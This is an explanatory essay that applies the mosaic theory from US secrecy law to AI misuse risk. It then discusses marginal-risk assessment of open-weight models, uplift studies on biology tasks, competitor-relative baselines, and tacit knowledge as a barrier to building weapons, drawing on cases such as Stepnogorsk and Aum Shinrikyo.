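# Does the Mosaic Theory Apply to AI? Secrecy Law, Marginal Risk and Tacit Knowledge

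## What is the mosaic theory, and what does its record in secrecy law suggest for AI?

The mosaic theory claims that individually harmless pieces of information can reveal something harmful when combined. Suppose a family posts photos from a beach abroad, an old property listing still shows their floor plan, and a neighbor complains on a forum that the alarm at their address has been broken for weeks. Each fact seems harmless on its own, but a burglar who reads all three can plan a break-in.

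Intelligence services work on this principle, both when they collect information about others and when they guard their own. The national security site Lawfare describes how American officials sent out a list of probationary CIA employees, hoping that giving only first names and initials would protect the employees. Former officials scoffed at this, because an adversary could match the names against driver's license and car registration systems, social media, and data from the universities where the agency recruits.

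The mosaic theory entered American law in the 1970s, in disputes over what the government had to disclose. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, quotes a federal appeals court that in 1978 described intelligence gathering, "in this age of computer technology," as closer to building a mosaic than to cloak-and-dagger work. The worry about language models is that a model that gathers and connects scattered public facts, about a pathogen for instance, may be hazardous even if no single fact is. People have argued over the theory longest in the law of government secrecy, so its record there is a reasonable place to begin.

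### Classification by compilation

US rules on classified information contain a precise version of the theory, called classification by compilation. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's order on classified national security information, lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information." *§ 1203.302* of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs NASA, has the same test in nearly the same words. The order was still in force in August 2024, when *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) reported that the Biden administration planned to release revisions to the classification rules before the end of that year.

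The order does not allow an officer to classify a binder of public facts merely because they have been gathered together, even if an enemy would find the binder convenient. The binder has to reveal something that the facts did not reveal separately, such as a link between a project and a supplier, and that new information has to be worth keeping secret. The phrase "mosaic theory" does not convey this condition, which is easy to forget.

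Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, defended a stricter rule under the earlier orders. He started from what nuclear officials called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide a piece of classified information so finely that every part comes out unclassified. If a secret photograph is cut into a jigsaw puzzle, at least one piece has to stay secret, or an adversary will collect them all and reassemble the picture. So if a compilation of unclassified items gives away a secret, somebody made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify the item that reveals it. Classifying only the compilation doesn't protect the secret, because an adversary can still assemble it from the unclassified items. Quist treated a compilation differently if an expert had added something of substance, such as a judgment about which of many published figures are reliable, because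 the addition may itself be secret. Effort alone did not count, so a list of unclassified facts stayed unclassified even if a clerk took years to assemble it.

Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This argument fails because it assumes that the damage from a combination is the sum of the damage from its parts, which the mosaic theory denies. The jigsaw argument is better because it needs no assumption about how harms add up, only the observation that an adversary can assemble public pieces too.

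The Defense Department took the opposing view, that a combination can supply an "added factor" that warrants classification, and courts have been receptive. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), which Quist recounts, a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them all, noting that requesters could avoid the compilation problem by having different people each ask for one unit. The appeals court reversed, relying on sworn statements from Army generals.

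### The argument about AI

Put as an argument about language models, the mosaic theory runs roughly like this:

1. The facts that a person would need in order to cause some grave harm are already public.
2. Scattering protects them: finding and connecting the facts takes time and expertise that most people lack.
3. A model gathers the facts and connects them into something dangerous for whoever asks.
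4. So the model is hazardous, although no single fact in it is.

This argument is a reconstruction, but people do assert parts of it. *The Second Information Revolution*, a commentary in The Daily Economy, argues that liberal democracies have long relied on "informational clutter" as a security feature, and that language models let adversaries exploit public data far faster than before.

Critics have challenged every premise. Those who ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what exists without it, doubt that the scattering of public facts still protected much once people had search engines. Others argue that causing the harm also requires tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that come with practice and are hard to put into words, so a person who held all the public facts would still lack part of what they needed. Critics who draw on secrecy law accept that connecting the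 facts can produce something dangerous, but ask how anyone could ever show, in a given case, that it had not.

Security engineers have their own reason to distrust the scattering of information as a safeguard. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a secure system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. It is unclear how much this principle helps with weapons, because Kerckhoffs was advising people who could redesign their system and keep a key secret. Nobody can redesign a pathogen so that knowledge about it becomes harmless, so obscurity may be part of the available protection, even though it is weak.

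### Pozen's critique

David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory, a note that the *Yale Law Journal* published in December 2005. The note examined the theory's use under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the statute that lets people request records from federal agencies. Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" in the abstract, but objects that agencies applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, overbroad and open to abuse, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen wanted judges to scrutinize such claims more closely than they had in most earlier cases.

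An interview Pozen gave to WNYC Studios in 2005 helps show how these complaints are connected. An agency argues that some adversary could use a document in some way, perhaps an unknown one. To rebut this, a requester would have to show that no such adversary or use exists, which Pozen considered "pretty much impossible." Because the agency names no particular adversary or use, it could make the same argument about any document, hence what Pozen called the argument's "limitless character." Officials will find such an argument most attractive when they know their other arguments are weak.

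Pozen's example of the worst abuse was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. The government had closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and the public without reviewing them individually, arguing that small details might add up to something useful to terrorists. The court let the closure stand and wrote, paraphrasing the government, that it was unable to see the mosaic. Pozen thought this was a crazy thing for a court to write, and asked why judges should be less able than any other body to see a dangerous mosaic in the hearings.

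At the time of the interview, requesters had defeated a mosaic claim in only one FOIA case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that do not require immediate notice to the target, and the government argued that adversaries could learn from the pattern. The judge analyzed the argument independently and found it too weak. Pozen pointed out that the government wins most national security litigation, so this record does not prove that judges go easier on mosaic claims than on others. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) is better evidence of how courts usually rule. It found that under Exemption 1, the part of FOIA that covers classified information, courts upheld the government's claims despite substandard submissions 76.2% of the time, and that the quality of the submission had no statistically significant effect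 on who won. The figure covers all Exemption 1 claims, mosaic or not, but if bad submissions do about as well as good ones, courts do little to restrain mosaic arguments that nobody can test.

Claims of this kind contribute to overclassification, the practice of keeping information secret when releasing it would not do enough harm to justify the secrecy. Officials have admitted for decades that overclassification is a problem. Quist cites a Defense Department committee that in 1956 singled out classifying compilations as an attempt "to do the impossible." The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records that Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010.

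Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the theory as a description from its use as an argument. The description is uncontroversial: insignificant information may become significant next to other information. But people usually invoke the theory to justify withholding records, silencing citizens or collecting what citizens would rather keep private, and those uses are controversial. The burglar example illustrates the description, but it doesn't establish that the property site should take down its floor plans. That would depend on how often burglars work this way, what house buyers would lose, and whether burglars without the plans would just look through the window.

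### Operation Mosaic

The FBI once tried to test the theory. According to *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, a December 2019 decision of the D.C. Circuit appeals court, the Bureau's director, William Webster, published an article in 1982 describing a test called Operation Mosaic. Webster worried that people could combine innocuous records released under FOIA with later releases, or with what they already knew, to uncover sensitive sources and investigations. *Operation Mosaic*, a public records request (Gradecki, 2016), adds that the FBI used previously released documents for the test and concluded that such combinations could reveal, for example, an informant's identity. According to Gradecki, the Bureau had never released any details or results. The FBI answered that it had no documents matching the request.

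Ryan Shapiro, the researcher who brought the 2019 case, got slightly further. A search for the phrase "Operation Mosaic" turned up five files, and the FBI maintained that none of them concerned the test. Two were about a human trafficking operation in which a business had "Mosaic" in its name. The FBI disclosed only that the other three held counterintelligence and organized crime information, the two programs where Webster had thought the mosaic effect "perhaps greatest." The court sent the matter back for a fuller explanation. In an earlier suit, the FBI had argued that Shapiro's requests, for some 350,000 documents, together formed a mosaic whose release could damage national security, according to press coverage quoted by Boing Boing (2013).

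Operation Mosaic is limited as evidence because outsiders know its conclusion but not how many records the testers had, how long they took, or how many of their inferences were wrong. A published test of this kind would have partly answered Pozen's complaint, since analysts can fail to identify the informant from released documents.

### When policy turned to the database

In the 1980s the Reagan administration extended mosaic reasoning from particular documents to the tools that compile them. National Security Decision Directive 145, which President Reagan signed in September 1984, warned that the information in government telecommunications and computer systems, "even if unclassified in isolation," can often reveal highly classified information. In 1986 Poindexter, the national security adviser, followed it with *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, which he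 sent to federal departments and agencies for immediate implementation.

In January 1987, *Physics Today* remarked on the policy's emphasis on electronic databases. That May, it quoted a recommendation to screen all candidate entries and either keep sensitive government information out of public databases or limit it to American and allied defense contractors. For companies that sold searchable access to technical literature, this would have meant a government filter on unclassified material. It was also hard to tell how much the filter would cover. The GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony from the auditing arm of Congress, described the directive's definition of sensitive information as including unclassified information on a wide range of government interests.

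Few opponents disputed that the government should protect vital secrets, but they argued that limiting access to unclassified information would hurt the United States more than its adversaries. In March 1987 the administration decided not to create the new category, although Agres later reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that the National Security Agency was still setting policies in the area. The retreat shows how strongly the people it would have restricted opposed the idea, but not whether foreign analysts had been learning anything from the databases, which neither side seems to have measured.

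This is a fairly close precedent for the AI argument, since a searchable database brings scattered information together. It is imperfect because a 1980s database returned a list of documents and left the user to work out how they fitted together, whereas a language model does some of that work as well.

### How far the critique carries over to AI

Pozen, Jaffer and Quist all wrote about government information, years before large language models. Applying their points to AI is an inference, and some points apply better than others.

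The mosaic theory's problem with limits carries over well to AI. Pozen told WNYC that people always make mosaics when they receive information, so every secrecy case is at heart a mosaic case. People likewise use models mostly to connect facts from different places, and a model does this when tutoring a chemistry student as much as when helping a would-be poisoner. A rule against dangerous synthesis has no clear limit unless it specifies which syntheses it covers and how dangerous they must be. Someone who calls a model hazardous because of what an unknown person might piece together with it, without saying what result would change their mind, is making the sort of claim Pozen objected to. Acting on such a claim would mostly burden students, doctors and researchers with ordinary questions. The trial judge's remark in *Taylor* also applies almost unchanged to chatbots, since a persistent user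 can ask for the pieces one at a time.

The analogy is weaker for the facts themselves, because in a FOIA case the government still holds the documents and a judge can keep them secret, whereas the facts in the AI argument are already public. By Quist's jigsaw reasoning this should count against restricting models, since a capable adversary can put the facts together without one. But Quist has classifiers assume that anyone who receives the information is highly qualified in the field and knows everything related that is already public. That assumption is sensible for a rival state, but much of the worry about AI concerns a person who is neither qualified nor well read. For that person, the effort Quist refused to count may have been the main obstacle. A model that identifies which published figures are reliable also adds something of substance, and Quist's rule against classifying mere compilations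 was never meant to cover that.

A FOIA requester can take an agency to court, though that may not achieve much. When a company decides what its model will refuse to answer, or whether to let anyone download the model, users usually have no comparable law under which to sue. An agency loses little by withholding a document, while a company that refuses too many questions loses customers, so one might expect less unnecessary withholding from companies. But a company with a commercial reason to keep its model closed would find the mosaic theory as useful as any agency did.

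The biggest difference between AI and secrecy law is that people can test models. No judge can release a document, watch whether a foreign service exploits it, and then take it back. Researchers can give a model to one group of people and ordinary sources to another, set both the same task, and compare the results. So the charge of unfalsifiability applies to untested claims about models, not to the AI version of the theory as such. The problem returns, however, when someone answers every reassuring result by saying that the next model will be different. That is sometimes true, but unless they state what result would count against them, their claim is as unfalsifiable as the agencies' claims were in 2005.

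### Cheaper compilation

One could also draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Perhaps mosaic claims sounded far-fetched in 2005 because hardly anyone had the time to read everything, and AI has changed that. Adam Klein, a former chairman of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, makes claims about language models that support this reply. Klein does not use the term "mosaic theory," so applying these claims to Pozen is again an inference.

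Klein argues that language models are suited to guessing the blacked-out text in documents the US government releases, because they work by predicting what text is likely to come next. A model may detect patterns in how officials write about secret programs, or in how they redact, that no human reader would notice. A foreign intelligence service has a limited number of analysts who know the American target, and with a model fewer of them could review far more documents. Wrong guesses would do little harm, since an analyst can discard them. There is plenty of text for fine-tuning such a model, including the documents that Edward Snowden took and whatever spies and hackers have stolen since. The most useful material would be pairs of redacted and complete versions of the same document, because the complete versions would supply the correct answers for training.

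This makes some mosaic claims more plausible, because a judge can no longer assume that nobody would bother to comb through ten thousand releases for a pattern. But the claims are no easier to check, and Klein's estimate that an adversary's guesses "might be quite good" is not based on an experiment. Klein proposes that, before releasing documents, agencies test whether models can infer the redacted text or draw secrets out of the whole body of releases. Klein concedes that this would give only limited assurance, since agencies would have to guess what data the adversary holds, and next year's models may succeed where this year's fail. Even so, an agency that had run the test could show a judge the result, whereas the judges in the cases Pozen criticized had only an assertion.

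Klein doesn't think more secrecy is the answer either, and calls drastically cutting transparency "deeply misguided" because the public's trust in the intelligence agencies depends on it. AI can also help governments disclose information. The State Department, for example, has used its own AI tool to review more than 450,000 old cables for public release.

The kind of compilation Klein has in mind also matters. An adversary who recovers redacted words has learned something that no released document revealed, which meets the requirement in section 1.7(e). A model that assembles published laboratory manuals for a beginner may reveal nothing beyond what the manuals already do. It saves the beginner effort, and whether that makes the model hazardous depends on how much effort it saves compared with patient use of a search engine.

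## How much does a model add to what people could already do?

A model's marginal risk is the risk of some harm when the model is available, minus the risk at a baseline. The baseline is whatever the analyst compares the model with, such as web search, closed models that companies run on their own servers, or models that anyone can already download. Suppose a type of fraud costs a country $100 million a year, and a new model would raise that to $103 million. The model's marginal risk is then $3 million a year. A demonstration that the model writes convincing scam emails does not measure this difference.

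*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People argue about the risks of these models more than the risks of most other models because a mistaken release is permanent. The developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards with further training.

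### Six steps

The method has six steps, which email scams can illustrate:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how it would work, and who would do it with what resources. A lone scammer and an intelligence service use different methods.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of the harm happens without open models. Scammers were sending fraudulent emails long before language models.
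3. **Existing defenses.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Ask what the model adds, given the existing risk and defenses. A filter that catches scam emails may catch them whether a person or a model wrote them.
5. **Ease of defense.** Estimate how readily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, including any forecast of how good or cheap models will become.

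Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects that included scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. As the paper points out, these six studies do not demonstrate an added risk on their own, though they may still be right and the risks they describe may not be small. A study that never measured the baseline gives no reason to think the marginal risk is either large or small.

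The track record doesn't settle the matter either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models for evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, because years without a catastrophe are evidence against the view that open models make catastrophes common, though they are little evidence about a harm that would happen once in several decades.

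Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their method. It does not compare the marginal risk of releasing a model with the benefits, or with what people lose if the developer withholds it, so it cannot settle whether to release the model. It covers only known types of misuse and misses dangers nobody has thought of. It can show where developers, social media companies and others need to work together, but it does not ensure that they do.

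### Two worked cases

The 2024 paper analyzes two cases in full and reaches different conclusions about them. One is the use of models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers and defenders already had tools for this, and defenders could use theirs to find and patch flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they expected models to help defenders too.

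The paper found considerable marginal risk in the other case, sexual imagery of people who did not consent to it. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But open image models made the problem considerably worse. Users could train them to depict a specific person, and people with no particular skill could then use the trained model. Victims had already come forward in several incidents. Since many of these models run on a phone or laptop, nobody could stop them from spreading, although platforms could still remove the images.

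The cybersecurity verdict is now out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

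This undermines the assumption of a stable balance, though it does not quite refute the 2024 verdict, which was about finding flaws and about open models, whereas Mythos Preview is closed. By restricting the model, Anthropic was in effect trying to preserve the other assumption, that defenders have the better tools. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. An estimate of low marginal risk can therefore be correct at first and badly out of date two years later.

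### "It is already on the internet"

People most often use marginal risk to point out that a model's dangerous-sounding answer is available online. For example, researchers had shown that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but Kapoor and colleagues note that the same information was on the public internet. This is a good response to the worry that a model reveals some particular fact.

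The mosaic argument starts from the premise that every fact is public, so pointing out that the information is already available does not answer it. In the burglary example, everything was online, and the question is whether the burglar would have put the pieces together without help. So the right comparison is between a person with a search engine and the same person, or a similar one, with a model.

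Researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from access to an AI model. Uplift is evidence about marginal risk, but the two are not the same. A model might triple novices' scores on a biology test yet add almost nothing to the risk of an attack, if the test leaves out whatever stops attackers. A model with a small average uplift might also add a lot of risk, if the few people it helps most are dangerous.

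### Text-only tests

Early controlled studies found that models added little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarizes two from 2024. OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks related to creating biological threats and found that those with its GPT-4 model were at most mildly more accurate than those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organization RAND had teams plan attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both studies could have missed a modest effect, and they tested models that are now far behind current ones.

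*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task. Participants working with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Those working without it could search the web but had to avoid AI features such as Google's automatic summaries.

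Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with the models divided by the odds without them. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Task set | Novices with search | Novices with models | Experts without AI |
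|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices using models beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But on several task sets the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were probably not using the models as well as they could have. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

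Models gave participants no advantage on one task set. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that Zhang and colleagues treat as a tie. They had given everyone the key scientific paper for this set, and they suggest that this turned a literature search into a reading task, which the models helped with much less. If so, the result is what the mosaic theory would predict, because the advantage disappeared once somebody had already found the important piece.

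This reading is uncertain. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants on this set, and the models did not automatically receive the paper. Elsewhere in the same study, Zhang and colleagues analyzed the written answers and found that access to models was associated with much more correction of major errors. They suspect that this explains the gains better than information gathering does. Spotting a beginner's mistake is not compilation in the sense used in secrecy law, so this evidence also points away from the reading.

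The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, some had experience testing language models, and a few found questions from two of the task sets online. More importantly, everything happened on a computer. People who correctly answer questions about an experiment may still fail to carry it out, and trials in real laboratories have given more mixed results. But the study does compare using a model with searching the internet, a comparison missing from the argument that the information "is already on the internet". For these tasks, search was a poor substitute for a model.

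### The shifting baseline

Zhang and colleagues had to tell the control group to avoid a standard feature of a search engine to keep them from using AI. A baseline of "search without AI" describes the world of a few years ago better than the one in which developers now release models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline and contrasts it with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

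The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of biological troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and rival open models performed about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. The new model therefore added almost nothing to what its rivals offered, but compared with a world without such models, it added a free source of advice with close to expert scores on the test.

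Critics worry that small increases in risk could compound when developers repeat the post-AI comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers release models one after another, and each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and truthfully reports a small increase. After ten releases, the risk is about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The tenth release alone adds nearly 8% of the original risk, although its developer still reports 5%.

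The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which experts from 30 countries contributed to, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It still considers marginal risk important for keeping interventions proportionate, but proposes first fixing a stable level of tolerable risk and then measuring increases against it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers should state increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

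Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company that assesses risk this way might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

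The companies reply that if a would-be attacker can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model inconvenience its honest users and protect hardly anyone. OpenAI says it would publicly acknowledge any loosening of its safeguards, remain more protective than the rival, and loosen them only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase. Anthropic says it would push for government regulation to reduce the total risk.

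This reply works only if the models are substitutes. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company makes them worse even if the first was just as careless. Models can also complement each other, since someone might combine two with different strengths into a mosaic that does what neither could do alone. A company can also easily misjudge a rival's capabilities or safeguards, because it sees only part of what the rival has done.

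Suppose two companies release equally dangerous, interchangeable models on the same day. Each release adds almost no risk given the other, so judging them by marginal risk makes neither company responsible for a risk that clearly exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a forward-looking version of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that normalizing such reasoning undermines the cooperation needed to keep anyone from building unacceptably dangerous systems.

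Defenders of marginal risk can fairly say that none of this discredits subtracting a baseline. The 2024 framework allows for several baselines, and its fifth step asks how defenses will adapt, whereas the example of ten releases assumes that defenses don't change. The problem is using one baseline for every purpose. A post-AI baseline makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know what the release would change. But a government deciding whether the total risk has become intolerable needs a fixed baseline, especially for open-weight models, because each release permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next.

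### Marginal risk in policy and practice

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers center their calculations on marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, also co-led the 2024 paper. The report compares models with earlier technology such as search engines, so its advice largely avoids the boiling frog problem, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed. It still takes the danger seriously, noting that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks from novices had grown even in the three months since its draft.

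*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It recommends the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them.

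This concentrates effort on the releases that would change the most, but it makes scrutiny depend on how a model compares with a frontier that keeps advancing. A model well below the frontier in 2027 might be more dangerous than the best model of 2025 and still get less scrutiny. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different threshold. They also want developers to judge an open model by what a skilled team could get it to do after removing its safeguards.

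Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied the rival-model baseline to an actual release. It compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open models. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, but four rivals were within about a point of it. Reflection AI concluded that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability was immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline. Beam may add little to what its rivals offer, but all five models scored far above the 31% that was enough to beat the median expert on this test.

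The company also ran a small trial in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival open model, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against fourteen weighted criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

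Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot establish that, because no group worked with search alone. The zeros suggest that neither model got a typical beginner very far in five hours. For a catastrophic harm, though, the typical beginner may matter less than the one who scored 56, and twenty participants are too few to tell whether that score was a fluke or whether a model greatly helps a small minority of beginners. Nobody tested that participant's plan in a laboratory, so we also don't know whether the participant could have carried it out.

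## Why might complete written instructions not be enough to build a weapon?

Carrying out a plan in a laboratory, even the best one from Reflection AI's trial, takes both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as a protocol or a formula. People gain tacit knowledge through practice or shared work and struggle to put it into words. For example, a recipe can include the instruction to knead dough until smooth, but a baker judges by touch when to stop.

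*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote in 1945 about the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but often cannot fully put into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that science depends on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods.

Biologists rely on tacit knowledge constantly. They say, for example, that the cells in a dish look happy, but a newcomer can't look up what a happy cell looks like. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Abi Olvera cites a protocol instruction to "pipette gently." How gently depends on the sample, and experienced researchers adjust the pressure of their thumb by feel. People often don't know they have such knowledge, so they leave it out of their instructions even when they try to be complete.

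The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put the first kind into words, though they usually discover it only by working side by side. The second kind is unconscious or too complex to express. Much of the argument about AI is over how much of the knowledge needed to build a weapon falls into each category.

### What held weapons programs back

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that expertise, organization and management limited past weapons programs more than access to materials or information did. The book compares the American and Soviet programs with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It draws on interviews with people who worked in the two large programs and on two years of field research in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley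 found that the programs were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors had paid for.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the belief that biological weapons are easy to make partly on an analogy with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, so analysts learned to judge nuclear programs by their access to materials and equipment. Most equipment for biological work has civilian uses and is sold openly. Analysts who applied the nuclear method to biology therefore concluded that biological weapons were easy to make, but they had shown only that materials were not the main obstacle.

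Knowledge was a much bigger obstacle. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute called Vector with leading virologists, and experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. The virologists still needed about five years to learn the work. The American program had started without such teachers, and its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough. Expertise with one organism also transferred poorly to another, so a group that failed with one and switched to another had to start learning again.

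Organization and management matter in this account because people pass on tacit knowledge by working together. Soviet planners built facilities far apart, and staff sometimes falsified results. The American program was poorly coordinated and repeatedly reorganized, while Iraq replaced capable scientists with party loyalists. Secrecy made these problems worse, because hiding a program from outsiders also meant stopping its own scientists from talking freely to each other.

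Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and the scientist said that of course they could. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley then asked the scientist to go through the work stage by stage. The scientist kept adding things the terrorists would have to know and people they would have to recruit, and finally conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. The exercise suggests that experts overlook how much they know when they call something easy, although an interviewer who asks about every stage will naturally hear about more difficulties.

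### Stepnogorsk

The clearest example of instructions falling short is the production of the Soviet anthrax weapon, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in a later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Scientists at a Russian institute designed the weapon, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce it. The plant's staff could not make the weapon, even though they had extensive protocols and samples of the agent.

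They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the designers came to Kazakhstan and worked alongside them. Even then, they needed another three years of experiments to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, the local environment and the expertise on site. It took them five years to achieve production, and the resulting weapon differed from the one designed in Russia. Producers of the Soviet smallpox weapon also failed until its designers came to help.

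The two delays at Stepnogorsk had different causes. The designers brought knowledge that was missing from their protocols, though perhaps they could have written more of it down. The next three years were spent learning how the process would behave in that particular plant. Nobody knew that yet, so no protocol could have included it.

The Stepnogorsk case is good evidence that documents and samples together may not be enough, even for a plant with state backing. It is weaker evidence about how long someone else would need, because Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a weapon for a military program, and eventually did.

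### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a non-state cult that tried to build a biological weapon, had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, according to Olvera. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo, but harmed nobody. They had made mistakes at several steps, and their specialists lacked the particular experience needed to notice them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

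Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American talk about how easy these weapons were to make was disinformation meant to make terrorists waste their time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that his group became interested in such weapons because its enemies kept saying they were simple to produce. If al-Zawahiri's account is right, exaggerating the danger may encourage groups to pursue these weapons.

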